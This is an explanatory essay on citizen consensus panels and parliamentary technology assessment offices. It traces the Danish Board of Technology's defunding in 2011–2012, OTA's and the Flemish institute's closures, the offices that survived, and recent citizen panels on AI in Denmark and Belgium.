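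The format of World Wide Views made it harder for citizens to influence decisions. A Danish lay panel reported to one parliament, which could legislate on the subject, while World Wide Views addressed nearly two hundred governments, most of which had probably settled their negotiating positions before the citizens voted. In 2015, the Foundation worked with the secretariat of the UN climate convention, which gave it a better route into the negotiations, although the secretariat does not decide what governments agree to.

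### Danish culture or a link to decision-makers?

Supporters of a cultural explanation can point out that no other country used the method as much as Denmark, which had a long tradition of *folkelig* debate. The French case also shows how culture affected the method's use. Marris and Joly describe a political tradition in which citizens are expected to disagree and an impartial state settles the matter. Most people, including the panel, therefore did not find it odd when Le Déaut presented his own synthesis of the citizens' views. The organizers refused to call the event a consensus conference, because asking citizens to agree sounded like manipulation. They had not noticed that the Danish guidelines allowed minority opinions where views differed widely.

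Seifert similarly contrasts Denmark with Austria, where parties, officials, employers and unions traditionally settled matters behind closed doors. But he does not think culture alone explains the failure of 2003. In his view, a conference attracts attention only if it may have consequences, so politicians must accept an unpredictable result and share some power. The Austrian government had offered neither. An identical conference in Copenhagen, run by an advertising firm on a subject nobody was discussing, would probably have disappeared just as quickly.

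Comparing exercises within one country is a better test. The British panel of 1994 had no decision to influence and achieved little. In March 2000 a citizens' jury, a similar small panel that hears witnesses, met in Leicester to consider a reorganization of the city's three hospitals. The health authority wanted to turn one of them, Glenfield, over to planned care and move some of its acute services, and 150,000 people had signed a petition against the plan. After four days the jury agreed that one hospital should specialize in planned care but chose a different hospital from Glenfield, and the authority accepted its recommendation. According to Goodin and Dryzek, one of the authority's administrators said the review would not have got through without the jury.

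The Leicester jury did better because the authority was stuck on a decision it had to make and could carry out the jury's advice itself, not because British political culture had changed between 1994 and 2000. The question was also local, and citizens already knew a good deal about it, so the case does not prove that a national panel on a new technology would have done as well.

A formal link can go further than this, even in a country with no equivalent of the Danish Board of Technology or Grundtvig. In 2004 the legislature of British Columbia, in Canada, asked an assembly of 160 randomly chosen citizens to recommend an electoral system, and promised in advance to put any proposed change to a referendum. Because of that promise, politicians could not ignore the change the assembly recommended, though voters narrowly failed to approve it.

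Yet a formal link to policymakers may have little effect. In France, an office of parliament convened the panel and the government had asked for the debate, but the government never answered the panel. In Australia, the state of New South Wales financed a citizens' jury on deposits for drinks containers, but the premier reportedly assured the beverage industry beforehand that there would be no legislation, whatever the jury recommended. The British government did respond in writing to the country's large public debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, promising labelling and measures to let modified and ordinary crops coexist. But it kept its case-by-case approvals, although the public's main message had been caution.

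In Denmark, only custom obliged politicians to answer a panel. Culture probably matters most in such cases, because it makes politicians more willing to listen when no law requires them to. It does not guarantee that they will, since attention to the Board's work declined in the 2000s even though Denmark's traditions of popular debate had not changed.

On this evidence, citizen panels can work outside Denmark and have some influence there, contrary to the claim that the method only works in Denmark. The evidence better supports the claim that the method needs a link to decision-makers, provided they still have a choice to make and have committed, before the citizens report, to responding. Few of the foreign conferences had such a link. Most of their conveners could copy the Danish procedure within a year, but they could not make members of parliament want the result.

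## Why did Denmark stop funding the Board, and what became of it?

Danish politicians were less attached to the Board than its foreign admirers supposed. A right-wing government planned to close it in 2002, when the prime minister was attacking experts who told people what to think. In 2011 a centre-left government ended its grant with the agreement of every Danish party in the Folketing, although the minister responsible insisted that he had no complaint about the Board's work.

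### The threat of 2002

Anders Fogh Rasmussen became prime minister in late 2001. In his New Year's speech a few weeks later, he called for a showdown with "arbiters of taste" (*smagsdommere*) on state-authorized committees who "decide what is good and right in different areas" (Horst and Irwin's translation). He said the government would close a number of expert committees, and its initial list included the Board.

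It was an odd choice, because the Board had spent more than 15 years helping laypeople question experts. Horst and Irwin see this as the other side of the *folkelig* tradition. They write that in an egalitarian culture, people routinely remind experts, including experts in deliberation, that their arguments count for no more than anybody else's. This may explain why the speech was well received, but they do not explain how the Board got onto the list or why the government took it off again. Perhaps someone simply listed it with the other advisory bodies.

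The Board survived on a smaller grant. In its 2011 comments on the later bill to abolish it, *Høringssvar vedr. udkast til lovforslag*, the Board put the grant at about 10.4 million kroner, nominally the same as in 1995, and blamed this mostly on a large cut in 2001. If prices rose by 2 percent a year, the same sum bought about 27 percent less in 2011 than in 1995. Since 2001 was slightly before the speech, either the Board was thinking of the change of government or it had lost much of the money before it came under threat.

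The Board made up for the cut by finding outside money. It said this let it do more with the same administration, work for local authorities and abroad, and keep a secretariat large enough to be a lively professional community. About 70 percent of its applications to the EU succeeded, and in 2011 it signed EU contracts worth 13 million kroner. That was more than its annual grant, though such research contracts usually run for several years.

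The outside money also changed what the Board did. Its last consensus conference, in 2005, was part of a larger, externally funded European project, and the Board had no plans for another when Horst and Irwin wrote their article.

### The agreement of 15 November 2011

Each year the parties in the Folketing agreed how to distribute the research reserve. On 15 November 2011 the governing Social Democrats, Social Liberals and Socialist People's Party agreed on the 2012 distribution with Venstre, the Danish People's Party, the Red-Green Alliance, Liberal Alliance and the Conservatives. These eight parties held 175 of the 179 seats, all but the four held by parties from Greenland and the Faroe Islands.

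The parties wanted to keep public spending on research and development at 1 percent of GDP or more. They raised the reserve by 300 million kroner to 986 million and paid for this partly by ending the Board's grant. Morten Østergaard, the minister who had to carry this out, was a member of the Social Liberals, the party that had originally proposed a technology board.

The sums below come from the bill in Folketinget and a later request to parliament's finance committee. The last row assumes that the state paid the full 3 million kroner it had offered towards the Foundation's expected losses.

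| Item | Million kroner | Share of the 300 million increase | Share of the 986 million reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Board's grant in 2011 | 10.5 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| Annual saving from 2013 | about 10 | 3.3% | 1.0% |
| Saving in 2012, after winding-up costs | up to 6 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Saving in 2012, after support for the Foundation | about 3 | 1.0% | 0.3% |

In a normal year, the Board's money covered about a thirtieth of the increase, and the parties had to find the other 290 million kroner elsewhere. In the first year it covered even less. The state set aside 4.5 million kroner to wind up the Board, and the support for the Foundation came from a fund for research infrastructure, even though the measure was meant to raise money for research.

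Act No. 559, Folketinget's *Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), abolished the Board. Accounts often credit a law of November 2011, but no such law exists. The parties made a political agreement that month, and the ministry wrote a draft bill, but the Board remained a public institution for another seven months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2011 | The parties agree to end the grant. |
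| 21 November 2011 | The ministry completes a draft bill. |
| 23 November 2011 – 2 January 2012 | The ministry consults organizations on the draft. |
| 1 February 2012 | Østergaard introduces the bill, L 79. |
| 9 February 2012 | The Folketing holds the first reading. |
| 17 April 2012 | The research committee recommends adopting the bill unchanged. |
| 18 June 2012 | The Queen signs Act No. 559. |
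| 20 June 2012 | The Act takes effect, the day after publication. |

The Board argued that the parties had agreed only to end the grant, so the Folketing could leave the Act of 1995 in place, run the Board on the 4.5 million kroner in 2012 and find new money for 2013. The notes to the bill give this reading some support, because the ministry wrote there that the parties had agreed to drop the grant and presented the closure as a consequence. Østergaard, however, later told the research committee that the parties had decided to close the Board. Either way, the Board's plan depended on someone in the Folketing being willing to find the money.

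### What the minister and his critics said

The ministry received 106 replies by the deadline, 98 of them with substantive comments. Most were negative, according to its summary for the research committee, *Kommenteret høringsoversigt til forslag om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (Ministeriet for Forskning, Innovation og Videregående Uddannelser, 2012). The ministry named one reply in favour, from CO-industri, an alliance of manufacturing trade unions, which welcomed the money for the research reserve.

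Most of the replies disputed the economics, arguing that the Board was worth more to society than 10 million kroner, that it brought EU money into the country and that outside experts worked for it without pay. About half mentioned its contribution to democracy. Many also objected that the Folketing was about to decide without an evaluation. Dansk Folkeoplysnings Samråd (2011), the council of adult education associations, wanted parliament to postpone the closure until after an evaluation. It remarked that the main reason seemed to be the research reserve rather than a lack of need for the Board's work. The council was hardly neutral, since it had the right to nominate one of the Board's governors, but the minister gave much the same reason.

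Østergaard replied that nobody disputed the Board's expertise and that the parties had not acted out of criticism. In a written answer to the committee, *Svar på L 79* (Østergaard, 2012), he described the closure as an economic priority to finance the larger reserve. He also rejected an evaluation, saying it would not produce more money for research and could not change how the parties had distributed the reserve.

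That answer is logical if the Board's performance was irrelevant. The Folketing ended the grant without examining what the Board had achieved, so the closure cannot be treated as a judgment on participatory assessment. The Board had asked the state's research agency for an international evaluation in 2010 and again in 2011, because the Board's legal basis was 15 years old. It expected to do well but admitted that the evaluators would probably have demanded changes.

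In the bill, the ministry gave a second reason for ending the grant, which was that it would open up the Board's field to others, including private organizations. The minister repeated this reason when he presented the bill to Folketinget, but it is missing from the draft of 21 November. The ministry seems to have added it after the consultation to answer the many people who feared that the Board's skills would disappear. It is therefore unlikely to have persuaded the eight parties in November.

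The closure also surprised some of the people who were formally responsible for it. On 17 November, two days after the agreement, Mette Bock of Liberal Alliance asked Østergaard where he meant to place the Board's tasks. Her own party had signed. In the list of protests compiled by Folketinget (2012), her question appears among letters from people who had no part in the agreement:

- EPTA's member offices asked the Folketing to reconsider and warned that the closure could cut Denmark off from international work on parliamentary TA.
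- The chairwoman of the German Bundestag's committee for technology assessment wrote twice. She found it difficult to understand why Denmark wanted to do without such an institution.
- NOAH, whose grant from the Board had annoyed Bertel Haarder in 1988, called it doubly ironic to close a body for involving citizens without involving anyone.
- At Roskilde University, 114 employees signed a statement against the closure, along with nine people from two other universities.
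- The journal *Nature* called the plan "ill-conceived" in an editorial.

The Swedish association Vetenskap & Allmänhet ("Public & Science") reported "shock and horror across the world" in *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011) and directed readers to a Facebook page for supporters. *Nature* was more restrained. It wanted to save the Board but did not insist on the full grant, suggesting that outside projects could help make up for "unavoidable budget cuts".

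In its report, *Betænkning over Forslag til lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the Folketing's research committee described the Board's work as independent, impartial and innovative, and as a valuable contribution to a complex and fragmented debate, but recommended abolishing it as a public body. The committee's members included Haarder, who had complained 24 years earlier that Denmark did not need a parliamentary folk high school.

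### Why the Board?

The research reserve explains why the parties were looking for money, but not why they took it from the Board, since 10 million kroner made little difference to a reserve of nearly a billion. In April 2012, on the same day that it approved the plans for the Foundation, the finance committee also approved about 229 million kroner in extra costs for a frigate programme (Folketinget, *Påtegninger til aktstykker, der er afgjort d. 11/4 2012 i Finansudvalget*, 2012), enough to fund the Board for almost 22 years.

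A small grant is easy to cut if no one with influence defends it. The Board was especially exposed because its grant was a separate budget item that the Folketing renewed every year. All the parties could also claim credit for more research. Once they had all signed, the Board had no opposition party to turn to, as it would have had if the government had acted alone. The stated reason is therefore probably true but incomplete, and the other explanations are attempts to say why the Board had so few defenders in parliament.

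One of them is its weak connection to the Folketing. Members of parliament had had no formal role in running the Board since 1995. The Board seems to have seen this as a weakness. The day after the agreement, it wrote to its council of representatives that it was asking the Folketing about a solution with closer ties to parliament. But the Board had closer ties before 1995, and the Progress Party still tried to abolish it then. The Board's hearings also gave politicians a practical reason to value it after 1995, and they evidently did, though not enough to fund it every year.

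Another explanation is that the Board had become less visible. It had stopped holding the consensus conferences that made it famous, and Horst and Irwin observed that science and technology had given way to globalization and immigration on the Danish political agenda. In 2011 the Board's governors and representatives reviewed its future and concluded that it needed more visibility and more work aimed at the press. This explanation fits parliament's lack of interest, but cause and effect are less clear, because the conferences were expensive and the Board's funding had been cut before it gave them up. The cuts may have made the Board less visible, which made it easier to cut again. None of the participants in 2011 and 2012 gave the lack of conferences as a reason for the closure.

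Maja Horst (2014) argues in *On the weakness of strong ties* that few ordinary Danes actively supported the Board, and that this may have been an unforeseen result of its success in becoming an established institution. This is plausible because the Board, unlike a campaign group, did not depend on finding supporters. Its money came from the Finance Act and its governors from established organizations. Its consensus conferences, with 14 citizens each, involved only about 300 panel members in total. The local debates reached many more people, but adult education associations ran them, and those who came may not have known that the Board had paid for them.

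The protests fit Horst's argument fairly well. They came from universities, environmental organizations, foreign parliaments and people who worked in technology assessment. The Folketing's list contains no letter from a former lay panel, but that is not strong evidence, because the list stops in January 2012 and a consultation mostly attracts organizations. Horst offers a reason why the politicians could stop funding the Board with so little harm to themselves, but the argument does not show that public support would have saved it. The parties settled the matter before the public knew about it, and the ministry had a draft bill ready in six days.

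The Board's success in raising money may also have hurt it. It won 70 percent of its EU applications, which could have made it seem able to manage without a grant, and the minister remarked that the replies to the consultation suggested good prospects for the Foundation in a competitive market. Yet his ministry had already conceded that outside income could not cover the Board's running costs, partly because the EU typically expects the recipient to pay a share. This explanation is a guess, since no document shows that the parties considered the Board's fundraising in November.

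The Board never regained the funding it lost in the early 2000s, and this connects the 2002 attack to the 2011 decision to stop funding the Board. The attack otherwise explains little about that decision, which a different government made without repeating the complaint about experts.

### From public board to private foundation

At the beginning of January 2012, the Board was still fighting for its grant and complained that it saw no sign of anyone working to continue its activities in another form. By the middle of the month, according to Østergaard, it had changed its approach and proposed a commercial foundation. EPTA explains that in Denmark this type of foundation earns its income from commercial activities and uses it for the common good.

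The proposal suited the minister. Østergaard (2012) told the committee he had calculations showing that shutting the Board down completely would cost about a million kroner more than continuing its activities in a foundation. He added that the first reading had shown broad support for the idea.

*Aktstykke nr. 65* (2012), the ministry's request to the finance committee, sets out the financial plan. The old Board put in 300,000 kroner, the legal minimum for a foundation of this kind. The Foundation would take over the lease, the unfinished projects and a reduced staff. The budget forecast a loss of about 1 million kroner in 2012 and 2 million in 2013, then a surplus of about 1.2 million in 2014. The auditor would not sign the necessary valuation unless somebody covered the losses in advance, because the Foundation would not otherwise survive its first two years. This was the reason for the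 extra 3 million.

After that the state expected the Foundation to support itself. Østergaard ruled out a fixed grant, which would have defeated the purpose of the closure, and refused to set up a special fund for assessments like the one the Board had requested. In the ministry's *Svar på L 79* (2012), he also refused to give the Foundation any special status like that of the government's own law firm. It was to compete for work on the same terms as everyone else. The Folketing could make a standing agreement with the Foundation if it wanted one.

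The Folketing chose a looser arrangement. In September its research committee published *Beretning om en midlertidig ramme for et samarbejde med Fonden Teknologirådet* (Folketinget, 2012), which set out a temporary framework for 2012 and 2013. Two members of parliament would join the Foundation's council, mainly because EPTA required its members to have a link to a parliament. A committee that wanted help with a study or a hearing had to apply to the Folketing for money each time.

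### Who pays and who decides?

A body that depends on commissions has to worry about who its customers are. The old Board faced this problem with its outside projects. It told the ministry that it had clear internal guidelines for accepting them and that it kept its governors informed about each one. The public grant helped, because the Board could turn down a customer and still pay its staff.

The Foundation's statutes (Fonden Teknologirådet, 2012) protect it mainly through rules on who governs it. The board has six to eight members. The council elects two of them, and the sitting board appoints another after consulting EPTA. The employees choose one outsider and may also choose one of themselves. The sitting board appoints the rest. Customers cannot buy a seat, and the minister, who appointed all 11 governors of the old Board, appoints none. Members must stay out of any matter in which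 they have a conflict of interest. Once the Foundation's finances are sound, any surplus must go to new activities within its purpose. No money can return to the founder.

These rules make it hard for one customer to take over the Foundation, but they do less to prevent the more ordinary danger that it avoids conclusions its next customer might dislike. The statutes don't specify who decides the question, the method or the final wording of a commissioned study. The council, which has 32 seats for 29 bodies ranging from Greenpeace to the employers' confederation, must also help raise money, and some of its members are possible customers. None of this shows that anyone improperly influenced the Foundation's results, but its independence depends more on its staff and on each contract than the Board's did.

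### What survived

The Foundation kept the Board's Danish name, much of its staff and its international projects, including World Wide Views. Lars Klüver, who had headed the Board's secretariat, became the Foundation's director. The Foundation's statutes repeat the Act's emphasis on methods that involve individual members of the population, but they add experts, stakeholders and politicians.

Other parts of the Act became optional. The statutes list the Board's legal purposes as examples of what the Foundation *can* do, while the Foundation's main activity is to carry out tasks for payment. They also replace the Board's duty to support a *folkelig* debate on technology with the option of contributing to *offentlig* debate, using the ordinary Danish word for "public". The drafters may not have meant much by the new word, but the argument for having a Board at all had rested on *folkelig*.

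The most serious loss was the freedom the grant had given the governors to pick subjects that no ministry or company wanted examined. In its comments on the draft bill, the Board advised the Folketing to concentrate on whether the Board should still be able to start its own advisory work with public money. The Foundation can still study a neglected subject, but it must first persuade a funder to pay for the work. Parliament also lost a yearly report and a public body with a legal duty to warn it about technologies it had not asked about.

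The formal connection to the Folketing weakened further in the following years. The research committee had wanted to preserve Denmark's place in EPTA, but in 2017 the Foundation went from full to associate membership, probably because its relationship with parliament had become too weak to meet the requirements for full membership. The Foundation then shifted towards work on democratic participation in general. It bought and merged with DeltagerDanmark in 2023, and in 2024 it changed its name from Teknologirådet to Democracy X. It still takes on projects about technology, including AI, when it can find funding.

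## Why did some assessment offices last and others close?

Two other legislatures have given up offices like the Danish Board. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1995. On 24 October 2011, three weeks before the Danish parties agreed to end the Board's grant, the leaders of the Flemish parliament in Belgium decided to close their Institute Society and Technology. Comparable offices in the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway, Germany, France and Britain have continued, so the closed offices may have had a design weakness that the others avoided.

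### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created OTA in 1972, when many members felt that the executive branch had nearly all the experts. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA's board consisted of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and a nonvoting director. Only the board, a committee chair, or the director in consultation with the board could start a study. The office set out policy options and left the choice to Congress.

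In 1995 the Republicans had just won both houses of Congress and wanted a smaller government. *On the Edge* (1995), a news item from the American Institute of Physics, put OTA's budget at $21.97 million and its staff at 190. Congressional leaders hoped to cut $200 million from the legislature's $2.4 billion budget, and closing OTA would provide 11 percent of that cut. The need for savings therefore explains OTA's closure better than it explains the Danish one.

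Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on the legislature's budget, gave duplication as the main reason for closing OTA. He admitted that OTA had done a good job but thought other congressional agencies, the National Academy of Sciences or private contractors could do the same work. Robert Walker, the chair of the House science committee, complained that reports came out after Congress had already decided. A full study took 18 months to two years, and OTA's director conceded that some reports were late.

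Some Republicans also considered OTA biased. They resented its work on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that OTA was "obsessed" with proving the plan wrong. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman, replied decades later that the technology plainly would not work as claimed and that OTA had said so.

OTA's most active defender was a Republican, Amo Houghton. He proposed to cut its budget to about $15 million and move it into the Congressional Research Service, which answers members' requests for information. COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), from a newsletter for social scientists, reported that the House had voted for such a transfer. The Congressional Research Service states that the amendment failed, but it also quotes a Senate committee report that confirms the House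 vote, so COSSA is probably right. The Senate committee opposed the transfer because it thought the Research Service would suffer. The Democratic senator Ernest Hollings then tried to save OTA but lost by 54 votes to 45, and House and Senate negotiators agreed to close it.

In *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, Leary (1995) reported that the office's supporters thought its neutrality had isolated it. John Gibbons, a former director, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Most members of Congress could not ask for a study and had no direct contact with the staff, so the new Republican chairs knew little about the office.

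Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created OTA, so the office still legally exists and lacks only funding. The House approved $6 million for it in 2019, but the final budget included nothing. In May 2025, according to Capitol Hill Citizen (2025), 34 House Democrats endorsed a request for the same amount.

### What the Government Accountability Office took on

Part of OTA's work passed to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO began with a pilot study of biometrics for border security in 2002 and had published 16 technology assessments by April 2020. In 2019 it set up a separate science and technology team at the direction of Congress. The team began with 49 people and planned to grow to as many as 140.

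The new team worked faster. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) counts 32 assessments and 53 two-page explainers since 2019, and more than 90 technical consultations for Congress in 2024. Brown's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists 44 assessments, finished or in progress, on subjects from cloud seeding to the origins of pandemics. OTA had published about 50 documents a year, though many were shorter than a full assessment.

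Being part of a large agency has not made the team safe. The House's spending bill for 2026 would have given GAO $415.4 million, about half its budget, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Cutting Congress's Watchdog Would Be a Costly Mistake*. CSRL, an advocacy group that wants OTA back, warned in *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress* that technology assessment might disappear altogether. Congress instead kept GAO's appropriation at $811.9 million. For 2027, a House committee proposed a 25 percent cut, while Senate Republicans drafted an increase of nearly 6 percent. Heller (2026), in *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts*, traces the dispute to GAO's findings that the White House had broken budget laws. The assessment team could therefore lose its funding over a dispute unrelated to technology.

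The team has also lacked a law of its own. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from a body that advises Congress, would provide one, along with a separate item in GAO's budget requests and authority to spend $13.4 million a year. Adjusted for inflation, that is well under half of OTA's budget in its last full year. Congress would still have to approve the money annually, and OTA closed when Congress stopped funding it, even though the law establishing it was never repealed.

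### The Flemish institute

The Flemish parliament founded its institute by decree in July 2000. Eight of the 16 board members, including the chair, were members of parliament from various parties. This gave the institute the formal link to politicians that the Danish Board lost in 1995. Ganzevles and van Est (2012), in *TA Practices in Europe*, put its yearly budget at about €1.5 million for most of its existence and €1.3 million towards the end. Parliament provided all but 3 to 4 percent of this.

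In November 2010 the parliament's leadership, the Bureau, appointed a working group to consider the future of this institute and two others, on peace and children's rights. EPTA reports that the Green party's representative walked out in May 2011, arguing that the group was prejudiced and too quick to conclude that institutes should close. The Bureau's stated reason was that parliament should not finance research that others could do better, and saving money does not seem to have been the official motive.

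The Green representative is the only politician who objected, according to EPTA's account. Van Oudheusden (2013), who interviewed politicians, staff and journalists, found that the group had settled the matter in private and that the media were much more interested in the other institutes. The technology institute may have contributed to its own obscurity. According to Ganzevles and van Est, the risk of cuts or "sudden death" had discouraged it from taking a bolder part in public debate, and it relied mostly on reports and a website.

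The Flemish parliament first considered keeping the advisory work in a committee of politicians and scientists, as in Catalonia, but soon dropped the idea. In July 2012 the Flemish government moved the research to VITO, a technological research organization, along with a significant part of the budget. The work continued in part, as it did in Denmark and the United States, but parliament no longer had its own institute.

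### The offices that still exist

In 2026 EPTA still listed the Netherlands, Switzerland, Norway, Germany, France and the United Kingdom as full members. The table compares the three closed offices with the surviving office in each of those six countries. The Danish entry describes the Board after 1995.

| Office | Legal basis | Governing body | Who sets the agenda | Who pays | Work with citizens |
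|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA, United States (closed 1995) | Act of 1972 | 12 members of Congress | Committee chairs and the board | Congress, by yearly vote | Mainly organized interest groups |
| Danish Board (closed 2012) | Act of 1995 | 11 governors, none from parliament | The governors | The state, by yearly grant, plus outside projects | Extensive |
| Flemish institute (closed 2012) | Decree of 2000 | 8 members of parliament and 8 experts | The board, after consulting committees | Parliament, by yearly vote | Regular |
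| Rathenau Institute, Netherlands | Ministerial order | A board from outside parliament | The institute, every two years | The education ministry | Regular |
| TA-SWISS, Switzerland | Foundation, funded under the research act of 2012 | Mostly outside experts | Its own steering committee | The federal government, through the science academies | Occasional |
| Norwegian Board of Technology | Government decision of 1999 | 15 government appointees | The board | The government, by yearly grant | Occasional |
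| TAB, Germany | The Bundestag's rules of procedure | The Bundestag's research committee | The committee, on proposals from other committees and party groups | The Bundestag | Little |
| OPECST, France | Act of 1983 | 18 deputies and 18 senators | Requests from the two chambers | The two chambers | Rare |
| POST, United Kingdom | Decision of the two Houses | Members of both Houses and outside scientists | The board | The two Houses | Little |

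Ganzevles and van Est classify assessment offices by which groups help run them. They put OTA in the same class as the German and British offices, where parliament shares the work with scientists. The Dutch, Norwegian and Swiss offices are in another class, which also involves government and wider society. OTA closed while the German and British offices survived, so an office can evidently do either under much the same model.

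### Members of parliament on the board

Having members of parliament on the board did not reliably protect an office from closure, even though politicians who help run an office should know its work and be ready to defend it. Two of the three closed offices had members of parliament on their boards, and half of the surviving offices have none.

The American case suggests why giving legislators seats on the board may not be enough to keep an office open. OTA's twelve board members were a small part of Congress, and in 1995 the House did not formally appoint its six. Houghton fought hard for OTA, but most members had never used it, and he could not make up for that. The Flemish office also closed, although half its board came from parliament.

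OPECST may benefit from a stronger tie to parliament, because its members conduct the inquiries themselves. A French parliamentarian who voted to abolish it would take work and some prestige from colleagues. This is a plausible reason it has survived, but the Rathenau Institute has lasted with a looser tie. The institute adopts its own work programme, and its founding order requires the minister to forward the programme to both chambers, according to the Ministerie van OCW's *Aanbieding werkprogramma Rathenau Instituut aan Eerste en Tweede Kamer*. The minister also sends them the annual report, most recently in June 2026.

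### A secure budget

All three closed offices depended on a yearly vote, which made them easy to close without an argument about their legal basis, but most of the surviving offices also rely on annual budgets. The clearest exception is TA-SWISS, which is funded under a federal agreement with the Swiss science academies for 2025 to 2028. Even this agreement gives limited protection. The Akademien der Wissenschaften Schweiz (2024) complained of a 2 percent cut that year, or 4 percent after inflation, and feared further erosion during the new period.

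Whether an office stands alone may matter more. OTA, the Danish Board and the Flemish institute were small, separate bodies, so a budget committee could remove each with a single decision. Most of the offices that lasted belong to a larger institution. Under the Rathenau Institute's founding order, published in the Dutch official gazette (Staatscourant, 2009), the president of the Dutch science academy legally represents the institute, and the academy appoints its director in agreement with the institute's board. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology runs TAB for the Bundestag, while POST and OPECST are part of their parliaments.

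A host institution can absorb a budget cut and has its own reasons to oppose closing the office. But the Norwegian Board has survived even though, much like the Danish Board, it is small, has no host and depends on a government grant. Norway's unusually comfortable public finances may be enough to explain this. A host can also bring its own opponents, as GAO's troubles show.

### Serving legislators or the public

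Another possible lesson is that an office should serve its legislature and leave public debate to others. The Danish Board devoted much of its effort to citizens, while TAB, POST and OPECST, which mostly serve politicians, have all lasted.

OTA is a strong counterexample. It worked for Congress alone and never ran lay panels. Some former staff insist that its process was highly participatory, but the participation they describe came largely from organized groups. The Rathenau Institute has kept its public dialogues. After a 2024 evaluation commissioned by the education ministry, it replaced its single programme council with six advisory groups that include "critical friends" from society, according to its *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026).

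Useful work for parliament did not guarantee an office's survival. The Flemish institute closed even though it spent a growing share of its time on short assignments for parliament, which members liked. In Denmark, EPTA describes a "remarkable decrease" in requests for parliamentary hearings in the five years or so before the Board's closure. It attributes the decrease to a sharper divide between left and right, which left politicians less interested in independent assessments. An office that serves legislators depends on their wanting neutral answers, and it has little control over whether they do.

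This political explanation fits the United States, where a new majority distrusted OTA, better than it fits Denmark or Flanders. In Denmark the two blocs agreed to end the grant, and in Flanders the working group included all the democratic parties in parliament.

### How much nine offices can prove

With so few cases, a good match between design and survival could be an accident. Suppose that four of the nine offices stand alone, the three that closed and the Norwegian one. There are 84 ways to choose three closures from nine offices, and in 4 of them all three closures fall among those four. If standing alone made no difference, this match would still occur by chance about 5 percent of the time. That might look impressive if someone had predicted it beforehand, but anyone who tries several patterns after the closures is quite likely to find one that fits this well.

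The arithmetic also depends on the cases being more independent than they are, since several of the European offices drew on the American or Danish example. The offices that have survived so far could also still close. A comparison made in 1994 would have counted OTA, then 22 years old, among the offices that had lasted.

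## How have citizens and assessment offices examined AI so far?

Since 2024, public authorities in at least five countries have brought citizens together to discuss AI. Most of these panels dealt with AI in particular public services, such as care for older people. Assessment offices have meanwhile studied subjects closer to frontier AI, including AI agents and the risk of biological weapons, apparently without lay panels.

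### Denmark's digital assistant

In February 2026, Democracy X, the foundation that grew out of the Danish Board, and CAISA, a Danish university cluster, began a series of "citizen labs" on an AI assistant that will be part of Denmark's digital public services. According to EPTA's *Citizen labs*, the organizers want to know what citizens think of the assistant, their hopes and fears about it, and which values should guide its development. The project runs until December 2026. EPTA does not say how many people are taking part.

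The labs are connected with the Digital Task Force for Artificial Intelligence, a national body concerned with AI in the public sector. The task force wrote its report, *More time for what truly matters* (2025), for the government and the associations of Danish municipalities and regions, so the labs have a link to people who can act on the results. Most foreign consensus conferences lacked such a link. But the citizens are advising on something the authorities already intend to build, and one section of the report is headed "We must act – even if we don't know all the answers".

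Work on the assistant went ahead before the labs had finished. Computerworld's *Danmark på vej med fælles AI-assistent til alle danskere* (2026) reported on 24 September that the authorities had an outline of what the assistant should do and how it might look. On 21 October the Agency for Digital Government announced that it had chosen a company, Nine, to help develop it. EconoTimes' *Denmark Awards Nine Contract for Shared Public-Sector AI Assistant* (2026) adds that the assistant will appear first on the state's main citizen portal and its health portal. The labs may have passed on early results, and the developers can still change the design, but the citizens can influence how the assistant works far more easily than whether Denmark gets one. The Board's 1987 panel could influence more, because the Folketing had not yet decided which gene technology to fund.

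Denmark has also considered a body to supervise AI. On 1 December 2023, Lisbeth Bech-Nielsen and other members of the Socialist People's Party proposed an independent supervisor under the data protection agency. Bech-Nielsen chaired the committee that examined the motion, but nine parties on the committee, with 142 of the Folketing's 179 seats, recommended rejecting it. Three parties, with 29 seats, supported it. The nine included the Social Liberals, who had campaigned for a technology board in the 1980s.

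Only the Conservatives explained their position in the committee's report, Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om oprettelse af et uafhængigt tilsyn* (2024). They pointed out that the Agency for Digital Government already housed a supervisor, and they expected an account of its work after about a year. The agency also chose the developer of the AI assistant in 2026, a double role that an independent supervisor would avoid. Such a supervisor would not have replaced the Board, because it would check how organizations use AI, not ask citizens what they want from it.

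### The Belgian panel of 2024

During its EU presidency in the first half of 2024, Belgium convened a citizens' panel on AI as its largest participation project. Wetherall-Grujić (2024), in *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI*, describes it as the first EU-level citizens' assembly on the subject. The organizers invited 16,200 people, and more than 1,000 expressed interest. This response rate of a little over 6 percent was about the same as for the Danish Board's invitations. The organizers then drew a stratified sample of 60 from those who had expressed interest.

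The organizers wanted the panel to represent the population but also gave young people extra weight, because they expected AI to affect the young most and because Belgians could vote in European elections from age 16 for the first time that year. A third of the members were between 16 and 24, well above that group's share of the population, and three were under 18.

The citizens met over three weekends between February and April. The organizers left the scope open, and at the first meeting the panel settled on six themes:

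- the environment;
- defence and security;
- health;
- the EU's place in the world;
- work and education;
- democracy and the media.

This avoided having organizers impose a frame beforehand, but it left the panel about one day of meetings for each theme. The Danish Board had preferred narrower subjects.

The timing also limited what the panel could achieve. The European Parliament held its final debate on the AI Act, the EU's main law on the technology, a few weeks after the citizens first met. The organizers hoped the panel would help shape Europe's longer-term view of AI and never meant it to discuss that law. The citizens were to present their conclusions on 25 May to policymakers, companies, journalists and civil society groups.

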